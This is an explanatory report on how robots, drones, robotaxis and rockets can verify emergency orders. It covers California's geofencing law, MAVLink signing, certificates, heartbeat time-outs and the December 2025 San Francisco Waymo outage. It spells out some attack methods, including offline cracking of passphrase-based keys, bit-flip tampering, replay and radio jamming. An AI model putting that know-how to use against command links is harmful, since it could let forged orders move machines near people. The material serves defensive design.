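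The best place for an authentication rule is the enrolment step. When an official gives notice that she wants to start issuing geofencing messages, the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply all the information needed for her to send them and for it to receive and respond to them. That information could include a password, an account on a secure website, or an agreement that messages will come only from the dispatch centre's registered number. The manufacturer could use that time to confirm with the agency that the official works there. During an emergency, it would then only have to check the password, which it can do within two minutes.

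But the statute allows an official to issue a message without having enrolled first. A manufacturer that ignored a genuine message because the sender had never enrolled might well be breaking the law. This problem is most likely to arise in a large disaster, when crews arrive from counties where no robotaxis operate and nobody has had a reason to enrol. The statute's reference to commonly available methods would also make it harder for a manufacturer to insist on special software.

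Companies will tend to obey doubtful messages, because a company that ignores a genuine one may lose part of its permit, while section 38751 contains no penalty for obeying a false one. Obeying is probably right when the order covers a small area for a short time. If ignoring a genuine message does 20 times as much harm as obeying a false one, for example, the company should obey any message with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5 percent) of being genuine.

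The ratio would be very different for a message that closed a whole city centre for a day, because passengers could be stranded and cars sent elsewhere would add to traffic there. A sensible company would direct its fleet first and then call the agency back on a number it already had. If the agency had sent no message, the company could lift the restriction after a few minutes. For a very large area, it might call before the two minutes ran out.

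### What companies ask of a caller

Tesla's plan has the clearest procedure. To request a geofence, an official calls Tesla and gives her name, agency, badge or identification number, phone number, the coordinates and the reason for the closure. Tesla then sets up the geofence for about an hour, unless the official asks for a different duration. The plan dates from August 2025, almost a year before section 38751 took effect, so the procedure may have changed.

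These details identify the caller only if somebody checks them. An impostor could invent a badge number or read one off an officer's uniform. The telephone number would be useful for calling back, but the geofencing instructions don't mention this step and go straight from the call to setting up the geofence. Even so, asking for the details may deter a casual prankster and would give the police something to investigate afterwards.

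Tesla is stricter when an official wants to drive the car. She must be in uniform and ready to show a badge or official identification to a camera on the pillar between the doors. A Tesla employee then verifies her identity and grants access to the controls. Having an official drive is supposed to be a last resort before towing, after the company has tried to move the car remotely.

Tesla requires almost no proof of identity to stop the car. The car is designed to pull over when an emergency vehicle follows with lights and siren on, and to park if somebody opens a door. Once pulled over, it stays there until a Tesla employee moves it or turns autonomous mode back on. By comparison, Tesla requires a few spoken details for a geofence and a visible badge for the controls. Requiring the least proof for a stop suits most streets, but not a railway crossing, where a false stop could kill the passengers.

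Zoox's car has no steering wheel, and only the company's staff can take it out of autonomous mode. Officials speak to a remote operator by telephone or through an audio system on the doors. In its instructions for fires and for emergency access to the cabin, Zoox asks callers to have the licence plate number ready. For cabin access, it also asks for the location. Those details identify the car, but anyone standing next to it could supply them. An operator who speaks to someone through the doors at least knows that the person is at the scene. Zoox introduced the door audio system before the law required it, and San Francisco's officials had used it by December 2025.

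Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders at over 150 agencies in person. Its web page for first responders does not explain how it checks who is calling, and refers officials in California to a separate protocol. Training should help genuine callers be quicker and clearer, but it would not by itself help an operator tell a trained officer from someone else who has the number. Tesla and Zoox print their numbers in public documents, so having the number does not show that a caller is an official. Someone could impersonate an official when calling any of these companies, unless the company makes checks that it doesn't publish.

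### San Francisco's objection to self-certification

The 30-second and two-minute limits will have little effect unless someone measures whether they are met. Under section 38751, the DMV may not renew or reinstate a permit, or let a manufacturer expand where and how its vehicles operate, unless the manufacturer certifies that it fully complies with the telephone, voice-device and override requirements. In its deployment rules, the DMV asks manufacturers of lighter driverless vehicles to certify that they meet those requirements and the geofencing duties.

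SFMTA objected that the rules rely only on this self-certification. It asked for monthly reports showing how many calls the company had connected within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many after more than two minutes. Dispatch centres and emergency agencies could see the figures. If a company's record was poor or getting worse, the DMV could require the company to improve before adding cars or moving into new areas.

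The agency had already pointed out in its June letter that the DMV wanted redundant communications and continuous monitoring for the link between a company and its cars, but nothing similar for the link between officials and the company. If the emergency line went down, firefighters might be unable to reach the support centre even while it was still in contact with all its cars.

The DMV requires a signature under penalty of perjury on the plans and reports in an application, which presumably makes companies careful about what they certify. But a company can honestly certify in January that it has enough staff to answer in 30 seconds and be short of staff by June. A deployment permit also lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it, so a company that already has one and doesn't want to expand might go years without certifying its response times, even though the duty to answer in 30 seconds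 continues.

Cities can't easily check whether a company answers calls within the time limit. If a company misses the limit on 5 percent of calls, a fire department that makes 20 calls still has a 36 percent chance of seeing no late answers. The company has the records for every city it serves, and monthly totals would probably cost it very little to produce.

But the DMV dropped a related requirement from its draft testing rules, which would have made manufacturers state the response times, locations and numbers of the staff who retrieve stopped vehicles. Commenters had argued that these figures change with a company's operations. The DMV kept the power to request information about particular incidents, which helps after something has gone wrong and a city has complained. Monthly figures could reveal a decline before anyone got hurt.

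When the DMV announced the final rules in April 2026, it listed system failures, immobilizations, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled among the data that companies must report. The list did not include how long companies take to answer officials' calls. If the DMV learned that a company was answering late, it could respond proportionately by limiting the company's fleet size, operating hours or area without suspending its permit. San Francisco's proposal would have given the DMV a regular way to learn about late answers.

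It isn't clear that any official has yet sent an emergency geofencing message under the section. Live in the Future says about a dozen Waymo cars sat in San Francisco gridlock on 4 July 2026 until their batteries died, and it attributes this to a breakdown in the geofencing process. But it also dates the incident to 17 days after the law took effect on 1 July, which would be 18 July. Given the conflicting dates, the article is poor evidence that anyone sent a message or that Waymo failed to act on one.

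## How an order is shown to be genuine

Suppose a fire captain wants an inspection robot out of the pump hall of a chemical plant. Her tablet sends an order by radio, telling robot 17 to leave the pump hall and go to the west yard. The order includes her identity and the time, 14:32:05. The robot should check six things before it obeys.

| Check | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Sender | A stranger with a radio sends the order |
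| Integrity | Someone changes "west yard" to "east yard" on the way |
| Freshness | Someone records the order and sends it again next week, during a rescue |
| Entitlement | A cleaning contractor with a genuine account orders the robot out |
| Intended robot | Robot 18, which is lighting the way for a trapped worker, leaves as well |
| Area | The robot applies an order about another plant's pump hall to its own |

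Authentication confirms who sent an order and that it has not been altered, while authorization determines whether the sender is entitled to give it. The robot can rely on the time, robot number and area in an order only if the authentication protects them too. Otherwise an attacker could take a genuine order and change the time.

### Codes made with a shared key

Encrypting the order would not be enough, because some ciphers let an attacker alter a message without knowing the key. One common kind pairs each bit of the message with a secret bit and flips the message bit wherever the secret bit is 1. If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted message, the same bit is flipped after decryption. Suppose the plant's map numbers the west yard 2 (10 in binary) and the east yard 3 (11). An attacker who knows where the yard number is in the message can flip its last bit and send the robot to the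 wrong yard.

Savchenko (2026), writing about distress messages in space, warns that if messages are encrypted but not authenticated, an attacker can alter them without being able to read them ("blind bit flips"). He adds that if messages are unsigned, any sender can easily confuse or overwhelm the receiver with counterfeits.

A *message authentication code* deals with both problems. It is a short check value computed from the message and a secret key that sender and receiver share. The captain's tablet computes the code and sends it with the order. The robot uses its own copy of the key to recompute the code from the order it received, and obeys only if the two codes match. Changing one bit of the order changes the code unpredictably, and nobody without the key can work out the new one.

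European train control uses these codes on the radio link between trains and the trackside centres that authorise them to move. The train and the centre each send a new random number at the start of a connection. Both then compute a temporary key from these numbers and a long-term secret they already share, and each proves that it has the key by sending a code made with it. Messages recorded during one connection will not be accepted in a later one, because the new random numbers produce a different key.

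De Ruiter, Thomas and Chothia analysed this protocol in *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols* (2016). Using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks automatically, they found that an attacker could neither learn the keys nor pose as a train or a centre. However, high-priority emergency messages carried no authentication code, which left a gap in the protection.

ProVerif assumes the cryptography itself is unbreakable, which may not be true of old algorithms. *An Attack Against Message Authentication* describes a weakness in the railway's codes that lets an attacker forge train control messages after observing two messages with the same code. A robot in service for decades therefore needs a way to replace its algorithms.

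### Message signing on drones

Many drones and their ground stations exchange messages in a format called MAVLink. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies an optional signing feature for version 2 of the format. The "signature" is actually a message authentication code, because both ends hold the same 32-byte key.

Signing adds 13 bytes to a message. One byte identifies the radio or network link, six contain a timestamp, and six contain the signature:

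signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link ID + timestamp).

The plus signs mean joining the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits, from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. The header identifies the sending system and the payload contains the command. An attacker can't change either of these, or the timestamp, without making the signature invalid.

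There are 2⁴⁸ possible signatures, so a random guess has about a 3.6 in 10¹⁵ chance of being right. An attacker who sent the drone a thousand guesses a second would need about 8,900 years on average.

Guessing the key may be much easier, unless it was randomly generated. MAVLink also lets users make a key by hashing a phrase with SHA-256. An attacker who has recorded one signed message can try phrases on his own computer until one produces the right signature, without sending the failed attempts to the drone. At a billion phrases a second, he would try every combination of eight lower-case letters in about three and a half minutes.

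A drone that supports signing may not be using it. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, signing is off by default, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*. Turning it on without loading a key has no effect, so the drone still accepts every message. An organisation could easily make this mistake and not notice, because the drone would respond normally to its own operators.

PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message even when signing is on: radio status, reports of nearby aircraft and collision warnings. It does so because some of the equipment that sends them can't sign. This seems reasonable for a warning, although a forged one might make a drone change course if its owner has set it to avoid traffic automatically.

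MAVLink suggests another use for doubtful messages. If a lost drone's key is corrupted, the ground station could still display the position the drone reports, marked as untrusted. Someone searching a field for the drone would lose little if the position were false.

### Stopping a recorded order from working twice

A valid code doesn't show when someone sent the order. An attacker can *replay* a recorded order without understanding it, and the code will still match. The receiver therefore needs each message to contain a new value, such as a counter or a timestamp.

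MAVLink's timestamp counts ten-microsecond steps from the start of 2015 and must rise with every message a sender transmits on a given link. A receiver rejects any message with a lower timestamp than the last one it accepted from the same source. If it has no earlier message to compare with, it accepts a timestamp up to one minute behind its own. So an attacker who recorded the captain's order at 14:32 could not replay it at 14:40.

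Read literally, the rule accepts an exact copy of the latest message, because the copy's timestamp is equal rather than lower. Software should also reject equal timestamps, because repeating "go to the west yard" changes nothing but repeating "move forward one metre" moves the robot another metre.

The protection also depends on the receiver having roughly the right time after a restart. PX4 saves its timestamp when it shuts down properly, but most people pull out the battery instead, and the timestamp then usually reverts to the time someone loaded the key. A drone that restarts in a basement, with no satellite signal to correct its clock, might accept an order recorded months earlier.

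A fast clock can make drones reject orders from other tablets. When a MAVLink device receives a correctly signed message with a later timestamp than its own, it adopts the later one. If one tablet's clock is a year ahead, every drone that receives its signed messages sets its own timestamp a year ahead too. The drones then reject orders from a newly arrived tablet with the correct time, because its timestamp is more than a minute behind theirs. The new tablet can catch up by receiving a signed message from one of the drones, but not if it can only transmit.

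Checking that timestamps increase doesn't reveal missing messages, because the receiver accepts any increase, however large. de Ruiter and colleagues found the same problem in train control, where an attacker could jam or delete messages without either side detecting it.

### What a shared key cannot show

If the captain, the plant's operator and a maintenance contractor all use the same key, the contractor can put the captain's identity in the header of an order and compute a valid code. The formula gives the same result whoever runs it, so the robot can't tell which of them sent the order.

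Investigators would have the same difficulty after an accident. If robot 17 drove into someone in the west yard and the captain denied having sent it there, the code in the robot's log would prove only that the order came from someone with the key. The robot also has the key, so its owner could have made up the log entry.

When the contractor leaves, the plant has to replace the key on every device. PX4 accepts a new key only through a USB cable, which keeps remote attackers from changing it but means somebody has to walk to each drone.

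Separate keys would solve this on a small site. MAVLink permits a pool of keys, though its standard C and Python libraries support only one per link. But a region with 500 officers and 200 robots would need 100,000 keys if each officer shared a different key with each robot. If each officer used one key for all 200 robots, anyone who extracted the keys from a single robot could impersonate all 500 officers.

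### Digital signatures and certificates

A *digital signature* avoids sharing the secret. The captain's tablet signs the order with a private key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which anyone may have. The public key can't be used to produce a signature, so nothing obtained from a contractor or a dismantled robot would help someone forge her orders. Her signature in the log is also much better evidence that the order came from her tablet than a code made with a shared secret would be.

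The robot still has to confirm whose public key it is using. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder. Suppose the plant has stored the state fire authority's public key in robot 17. The captain's order arrives with her certificate, which the authority has signed. The robot uses the authority's key to check the certificate, then uses the captain's public key from the certificate to check the order. The authority's key is the only one the robot needs in advance, so it can verify the order without any earlier contact with the captain or her department.

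On Europe's railways, a key-management centre currently helps protect the connections between trains and trackside equipment. Under the railways' plan in the ERTMS Users Group's *ESCG Threat and Risk Analysis* (2023), public-key cryptography would take over that role, although the centre would stay in use.

### Certificates that list what the holder may do

A certificate containing only a name would let the robot confirm the captain's identity, but not her authority to order it out. IEEE 1609.2, an American standard for messages between vehicles and roadside equipment, puts permissions in the certificate as well. *Provider Service Identifiers (PSID) and Service Specific Permissions (SSP) Technical Primer* (Schneeberger, Anderson and O'Hara, 2019), written for the US Department of Transportation, explains how this works.

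A number in the certificate, the PSID, identifies an application for which the holder may send signed messages. A second field, the SSP, can give the holder special privileges within that application. An ambulance's certificate might allow it to change traffic lights in its favour, while a city bus's might allow it only to request priority. A delivery van with a genuine certificate might still get no response from the lights.

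The sender also has to declare which application a message belongs to, and the message definition published by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, includes a header field for this. The receiver can compare the declared application with the certificate, so a certificate for reporting a vehicle's position won't work for changing traffic lights.

The companion standard SAE J2945/5 covers how to design these permissions. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it calls for them when an application's activities have different effects on security or belong to different roles. Stopping a robot, ordering it to withdraw and restarting it fit that description. A dispatcher's certificate could allow stops and withdrawals, and the duty supervisor's could also allow restarts. Spot's leases can't separate these permissions.

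People would have to agree on what the permissions mean, and experience with cars suggests this takes time. Schneeberger and colleagues describe pilot projects in New York, Tampa and Wyoming that found no official guidance on permissions for many of their applications and had to write their own with their suppliers. The pilots also dropped permissions from the basic messages in which vehicles report position and speed, after others in the field objected to defining at enrolment what a vehicle may do. They kept permissions for traffic-signal and map messages, partly to stop anyone forging speed limits.

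Permissions also have to be in place before the emergency. Schneeberger and colleagues warn that if a device enrols without the right ones, technicians may have to remove it from its pole or vehicle to set it up again. If a fire department discovered during a fire that its certificates covered traffic lights but not robots, it could not correct them that day.

Even if the permission is well designed, the captain's certificate can show only that she may order robots to withdraw in general. Another captain may be in charge of this fire, so the robot or its operator would also need to know who is commanding the incident.

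### Orders given by voice

Many orders from outside the organisation will first be given by voice, particularly in California, where section 38751 has no rule for checking who is calling. The remote operator who takes the call must resolve any doubt about the caller, because the robot can verify only the operator's signature on the command.

A live conversation is good protection against someone replaying a recorded order, because the operator can ask a question that the recording won't answer. For example, the operator can ask what is parked next to the robot and check the answer against the camera picture. A correct answer also suggests that the caller is at the scene. Reading the order back catches mishearings, such as "west" for "east".

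The operator can check the sender by calling the fire department back on a number already on file. The number displayed on an incoming call is poor evidence because callers can fake it. If the department's dispatcher confirms the order, the operator has good reason to think the department wants the robot moved. The dispatcher can also confirm that the captain is in charge, which the operator can't tell from her voice or badge number. But a call-back takes time, and in a large fire the call may go unanswered.

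An agency could instead send the order through its dispatch system, which requires staff to log in. A login shows which dispatcher's account was used, but not whether the dispatcher was the person using it or heard the captain correctly. The system can also attach the order to an incident that other people have reported. An impostor would then need both access to an account and a real or invented emergency.

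A code word is faster than a call-back but works only until someone overhears it on the radio. A list of single-use code words would stop an eavesdropper from reusing one, but the captain would have to carry the list and keep track of which word came next, which would be difficult at a fire.

### What goes wrong in an emergency

Strict checks can block orders from the people who most need to give them. Suppose fire crews' certificates last a week and their tablets renew them over the mobile network. If a flood cuts off the network for ten days, every certificate will expire while the crews are still at work.

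An expired certificate can show who the captain was last week, but not whether she still has the job. A robot could reasonably accept her order to stop on a level floor, and perhaps to withdraw to a place the plant has already marked as safe. Restarting the robot near people should require stronger proof of authority.

A robot whose clock is wrong may reject a valid certificate. If the clock has reset to 2015, the robot will treat the captain's certificate as not yet valid. If the clock is running slow, the robot may accept an expired certificate.

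The robot doesn't need a clock to check that an order is fresh. It can send a random number and require the captain's tablet to sign it together with the order. Train control uses random numbers in a similar way at the start of each connection. The method requires an extra exchange of messages and fails on a one-way link. The robot would still need a clock to check expiry dates.

Crews from another district may have certificates from an authority whose public key isn't in the robot, or no certificates at all. Regional authorities could sign one another's keys in advance, but few would think to arrange this before their first big fire with robots. MAVLink's suggested physical alternative is a button that, when pressed during startup, makes the machine accept unsigned messages. This is convenient on a workbench, but in a burning pump hall someone would have to go in and restart the robot, which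 defeats much of the purpose of ordering it out remotely.

The most practical solution is probably for the visiting captain to tell the plant's operator what she wants, and for the operator to sign the command. The operator can see her uniform and fire engine, which is better evidence than most computers could get. This only works if the operator is still there and willing to help.

Without a network, a robot also can't check whether an authority has revoked a certificate. It can keep a list of revoked certificates and update it whenever it has a connection. Suppose 10,000 officers have certificates and departments revoke about ten a week, mostly because people retire or lose their tablets. A robot with a week-old list would wrongly accept about ten certificates, including any that a thief is using. If it rejected everyone until it had a fresh list, it would reject more than 9,900 legitimate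 officers. For withdrawal orders, relying on the old list for a few days seems clearly better.

### How much proof each order needs

As before, *F* is the harm from obeying a false order and *M* the harm from refusing a genuine one. Let *a* be the share of incoming orders that are genuine and *e* the chance that a false order passes the check. If genuine orders always pass, obeying the orders that pass does less harm than refusing them when

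*e* < *aM* / ((1 − *a*)*F*).

The ratios of harm in the table below are invented, but they show how quickly the requirement changes.

| Order | *M*/*F* | Largest tolerable *e* if half the orders are genuine | If 1 percent are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on a level floor | 100 | No check needed | No check needed |
| Stop on a stairway above a worker | 1 | Almost no check needed | 1 in 99 |
| Withdraw, leaving a worker without a light | 1/10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 990 |
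| Restart near people | 1/1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 99,000 |

A random guess at a MAVLink signature would fail more than 99.9999 percent of the time, so a valid signature meets even the strictest of these tests, and a sender with a working key gains nothing from a weaker one. The differences between the tests matter for people without a key, such as the visiting captain or a telephone caller. A badge number given over the phone may be enough to stop a robot on a level floor, but it shouldn't be enough to restart one.

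Weak proof is enough for a stop order only where stopping does little harm. *How secure is ERTMS?* found that the railway's policy of "if in doubt, stop the train" lets an attacker halt trains when and where he chooses. The policy makes it hard to cause a crash, which would be much worse for passengers than being stuck in a tunnel, but stuck passengers may still be in danger if there is smoke.

Small harms also add up when false orders are easy to send. If each false stop lasts ten minutes and a prankster triggers 100 a day, the robot loses almost 17 hours. A site could let an unverified caller halt the robot for a minute while the operator checks, and require better proof for anything longer. The one-minute halt would have to be an ordinary one, because an emergency stop needs a manual reset.

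### Rocket flight termination

Officials at rocket and missile ranges can send a command that destroys a vehicle before it endangers people on the ground. Rejecting a genuine command could kill many people, obeying a false one destroys the vehicle, and calling back a minute later can't correct either mistake.

On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed US Air Force aircraft, crashed in California after receiving a command meant for a test. Flight International valued the aircraft at $45 million and reported that a transmitter at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada had sent the signal while staff prepared for Global Hawk flights the following month. An earlier article by Norris put the source more than 250 kilometres away. The two ranges didn't have to coordinate their frequencies, and the aircraft was flying high enough to receive signals from both.

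The aircraft shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a dive that would destroy it, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. It could not distinguish the Nellis command from one sent by its own team. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system (FTS)* (1999) records no injuries.

The older termination systems used sequences of audio tones. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, describes the more secure of the two main types as "secure but not encrypted". The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) explains that ranges also relied on transmitter power, because a receiver of this type locks on to the strongest signal. An outsider would therefore have to overpower the range's own transmitter. But no termination transmitter was operating that day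 at Edwards, the Global Hawk's home range, so the signal from Nellis probably did not have to overpower another signal.

The Range Commanders Council, which represents the US test ranges, proposed a digital message with 64 encrypted bits. Of these, 16 identify the range, 4 the transmitter and 20 the vehicle, while 12 are for a counter, 6 are for the command and the rest have other uses. An aircraft set to accept commands only from Edwards would have rejected a message from Nellis because the range number would have been wrong.

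The encryption serves to authenticate the sender, not to keep the command secret, since, as the council remarks, "an exploding missile is not a subtle event". Any 64 random bits decrypt into some message, so the receiver has to check that certain bits have the expected values. The fields for range, transmitter and vehicle total 40 bits, the number the US National Security Agency had recommended for authentication. A random message therefore has about a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of passing, or 1 in 1.1 trillion.

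If the receiver accepts any of the 16 possible transmitters, the 4 bits that identify the transmitter no longer help detect a false message, and the chance of accepting one rises to about 1 in 69 billion. That is still tiny, but the check would eventually become weak if a designer kept adding acceptable values for convenience.

Because of the counter, a recorded command will not work later, so staff can test the real command by radio. Under the old system, staff at secure ranges never transmitted the operational destruct codes before launch, because anyone listening could have recorded and replayed them. A plant that used a counter could also rehearse its real withdrawal orders.

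As with MAVLink's timestamp, designers must decide whether a receiver should accept a counter value equal to the last one. The council first thought that each value should be higher than the last, but came to favour accepting equal values when the transmitter repeats a command continuously. A 12-bit counter has only 4,096 values, so it would run out in under three and a half minutes if it advanced with every message at 20 messages a second.

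Commands with stronger security took longer at the Eastern Range in Florida. In the council's survey, a command took 262 milliseconds without security, 1,060 with security on an uncrewed flight, and 2,033 with security on a crewed one. A rocket travelling at one kilometre per second covers about 260 metres in the shortest time and two kilometres in the longest. The times are for the older equipment, and checking a code on a modern computer takes far less than a millisecond.

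Authenticating the sender may not stop a false command that arises within the authorised system. In November 2001, a missile launched from Alaska was destroyed about 55 seconds into a normal flight, during an attempt to transfer control from a transmitter on the ground to one on an aircraft. NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) found no safety problem with the missile or its course. Both transmitters were part of the same operation, so checking only that the sender belonged to it would not have blocked a command from either one.

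Tow lists both losses among the events that led to the encrypted system. The system first flew operationally in July 2010, more than eleven years after the Global Hawk crash, and by March 2011 it had completed about 80 ground and flight tests without a failure. That is encouraging, but 80 tests are too few to rule out a 3 percent failure rate, which would be far too high for a system that has to destroy a stray rocket.

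The acceptable risk of a false command also depends on who is aboard. NASA (2023) warns that companies developed commercial termination units for uncrewed rockets and are now reusing them on crewed ones. The units protect the public and ground crews but lack the controls against accidental activation that a crewed ascent requires.

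## When the order cannot arrive or cannot be carried out

A genuine order may never reach the robot. Steel and concrete block radio signals, and an emergency can knock out power and the networks that carry commands. A robot that receives the order may still have no way out, or may have to wait for a remote operator who is busy with hundreds of other machines.

### The heartbeat rule

The usual protection against a lost stop order is to let the robot work only while it keeps receiving permission. Its controller sends a *heartbeat*, a short message repeated at regular intervals to show that the controller is still connected and still permits operation. If the heartbeats stop for longer than a set time, the robot stops. A dead man's handle works the same way, applying a train's brakes when the driver lets go. Spot's stop endpoints also follow this rule.

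Boston Dynamics similarly encourages programmers to send Spot short-lived movement commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the sending program fails. If a program crashes just after sending "walk forward for half a second", the robot walks for at most half a second, whereas after "walk to the far wall" it could cross the whole room.

The difficult part is choosing how long the robot should wait. Suppose a controller sends 10 heartbeats a second to a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, and the radio link loses 10 percent of them at random. If the robot stops after *k* missed messages in a row, the expected number of false stops per hour is

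36,000 × 0.9 × 0.1ᵏ.

The robot is sent 36,000 messages an hour, and a false stop occurs when one arrives and the next *k* are lost. With a time-out of five messages, this happens about 0.3 times an hour, and with ten, about once in 35 years. But the longer time-out also doubles the distance the robot travels before it reacts to a real loss of permission, from 0.75 to 1.5 metres, and braking adds to both distances.

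Real losses tend to come in bursts, so ten is a less obvious choice than that arithmetic makes it seem. If a steel tank blocks one message, it will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later. A robot switching between Wi-Fi access points may miss every message until it reconnects.

If the link still loses 10 percent of messages overall, but half of all lost messages are followed by another loss, the expected number of false stops per hour becomes 3,600 × 0.5ᵏ.

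| Missed messages before stopping | Distance before reacting | False stops, random losses | False stops, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 m | One every 3 hours | 112 an hour |
| 10 | 1.5 m | One in 35 years | One every 17 minutes |
| 20 | 3 m | Practically none | One every 12 days |

The designer needs to measure how long gaps in communication last in the building where the robot will work. A designer who measured only the average message loss would expect the robot to run for decades before the ten-message time-out stopped it, but the robot would stop before finishing its first inspection.

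A robot can tolerate longer gaps between messages if it slows down. At 0.5 metres per second, it travels only 0.75 metres while waiting 1.5 seconds for a message. It could therefore drop to that speed after the first few missed messages and stop only if no more arrived. This would not help a drone that has to keep its speed up to stay in the air.

### What to do after losing the link

A *lost link* is the loss of the connection between a robot and whoever controls it. The designer has to decide beforehand what the robot will do when this happens, and the same choice can have very different results in different machines.

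| Behaviour | Legged robot | Multirotor drone | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Sits and cuts power, perhaps in a doorway or on stairs | Falls if the motors stop in the air | Stands in its lane |
| Hold | Stands in place until the battery runs low | Hovers until the battery runs low | Stands in its lane |
| Return | Walks back, perhaps into people who are leaving | Flies home if it has the charge and can tell where it is | Drives to its depot through the disrupted area |
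| Continue | Keeps working, perhaps in a gas leak | Finishes its flight, perhaps near a rescue helicopter | Finishes its trip if it needs no help |

For a legged robot on a level floor, it seems best to stop briefly, in case the radio gap is short, and then return. Spot's newer software lets programmers set up this sequence. On a stairway, standing still is probably safer than sitting or turning round.

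A drone can hover only while it has enough charge to get home. If its battery will last 12 more minutes, the flight home takes 5, and the owner wants 3 in reserve, it can hover for at most 4 minutes. After that it has to return or land, even if the operator is about to reconnect.

A driverless car steers itself, so losing the link matters little until it needs advice. It should usually keep driving until it can pull over. The European Union requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically when the validation signal fails to arrive, which makes sense for a digger that cannot steer without its driver.

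Each of these behaviours is the same whether the link failed because the operator walked behind a wall or because the building is on fire. A site can reduce this problem by giving the robot a route and a waiting place before each mission, while people still have time to check that both are clear. If the link then fails, this stored instruction may be the only withdrawal order the robot can follow.

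### Blocking the radio

The heartbeat rule lets anyone who can block the radio stop the robot, without a password, a key or a recording of an earlier order. An attacker can *jam* the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Authentication stops him from forging permission to keep moving, but it doesn't prevent jamming, because the robot stops when no message arrives.

A jammer close to the robot can work with little power. In the open, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the operator is 100 metres away with a 1-watt transmitter, a jammer 10 metres from the robot can match the operator's signal with about a hundredth of a watt, which is less than an ordinary Wi-Fi device can transmit.

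The robot's lost-link behaviour affects what an attacker can achieve by cutting the link. If the robot returns when it loses contact, the attacker can take it away from a trapped worker who needs its light. If it continues, he can prevent anyone at a distance from stopping it. For a ground robot working around people, being unable to stop it remotely is probably the worst outcome, so stopping or holding is still the better default wherever standing still does little harm.

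A second link on another frequency makes jamming harder and keeps the robot reachable if the first link drops out by accident. It helps less if both links depend on the same mast or power supply. A cable is very hard to jam but can snag. A physical stop button needs no link, but somebody has to reach it. A site that expects jamming should not count on being able to send a withdrawal order during the emergency.

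### The San Francisco outage of December 2025

Even when the link works, there may be too few people at the other end. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car first sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then waits until someone answers.

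In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual, and the operators fell behind. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

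City officials had been trying to get cars moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first responder hotline and that one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive. Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026) quotes a message from 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

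Waymo suspended service nine minutes later. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Lurie said the company complied when he asked it to clear the roads. In its filing, Waymo attributed the suspension to street conditions. Both may have contributed. Either way, a fire captain can't rely on being able to call the company's chief executive.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least 120 seconds and that, by the Commission's definition, required outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the rest. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with vehicles, since Waymo's figures show an average of just under two stops per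 car.

Waymo cautions that these stops do not measure its effect on traffic. Some were caused by congestion, other people's erratic driving or routine waits behind another vehicle rather than by dark signals. The company says it cannot always tell whether a car needed help without an expert review of each stop. The retrievals also include cars already parked out of the way. The total therefore probably overstates how often a Waymo car blocked the road because of a dark signal.

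The 96 percent figure could also understate the disruption, because a car counts as resolved whether it drives on after two minutes or forty. The Commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's answer gave no durations. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Long stops affect emergency crews the most. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. In its filing, Waymo does not describe the crews' experience but says it knows of two cars that first responders moved by hand.

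Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) blames the city's gridlock mainly on the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. That is plausible for the city as a whole, but it does not excuse a 53-minute wait on an emergency line. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are not entirely separate, because Waymo had designed the cars to depend on prompt answers from people.

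In a December letter two days before the outage, SFMTA warned that the DMV's draft rules set no time limit for answering a vehicle's request for help. A car could wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the company might not have to report it as immobilized.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert could have helped in December, when almost an hour passed between the start of the overload and the suspension. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. This deals with a narrower problem, since a flood or an earthquake would raise questions unrelated to traffic lights.

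### How many operators a fleet needs

The average number of busy operators is

*N* × *s* / *T*,

where *N* is the number of vehicles, *s* the time an operator spends on each request and *T* the time between requests from one vehicle. If 800 vehicles each send a request every 10 minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds, 40 operators are busy on average. If requests double, the company needs 80.

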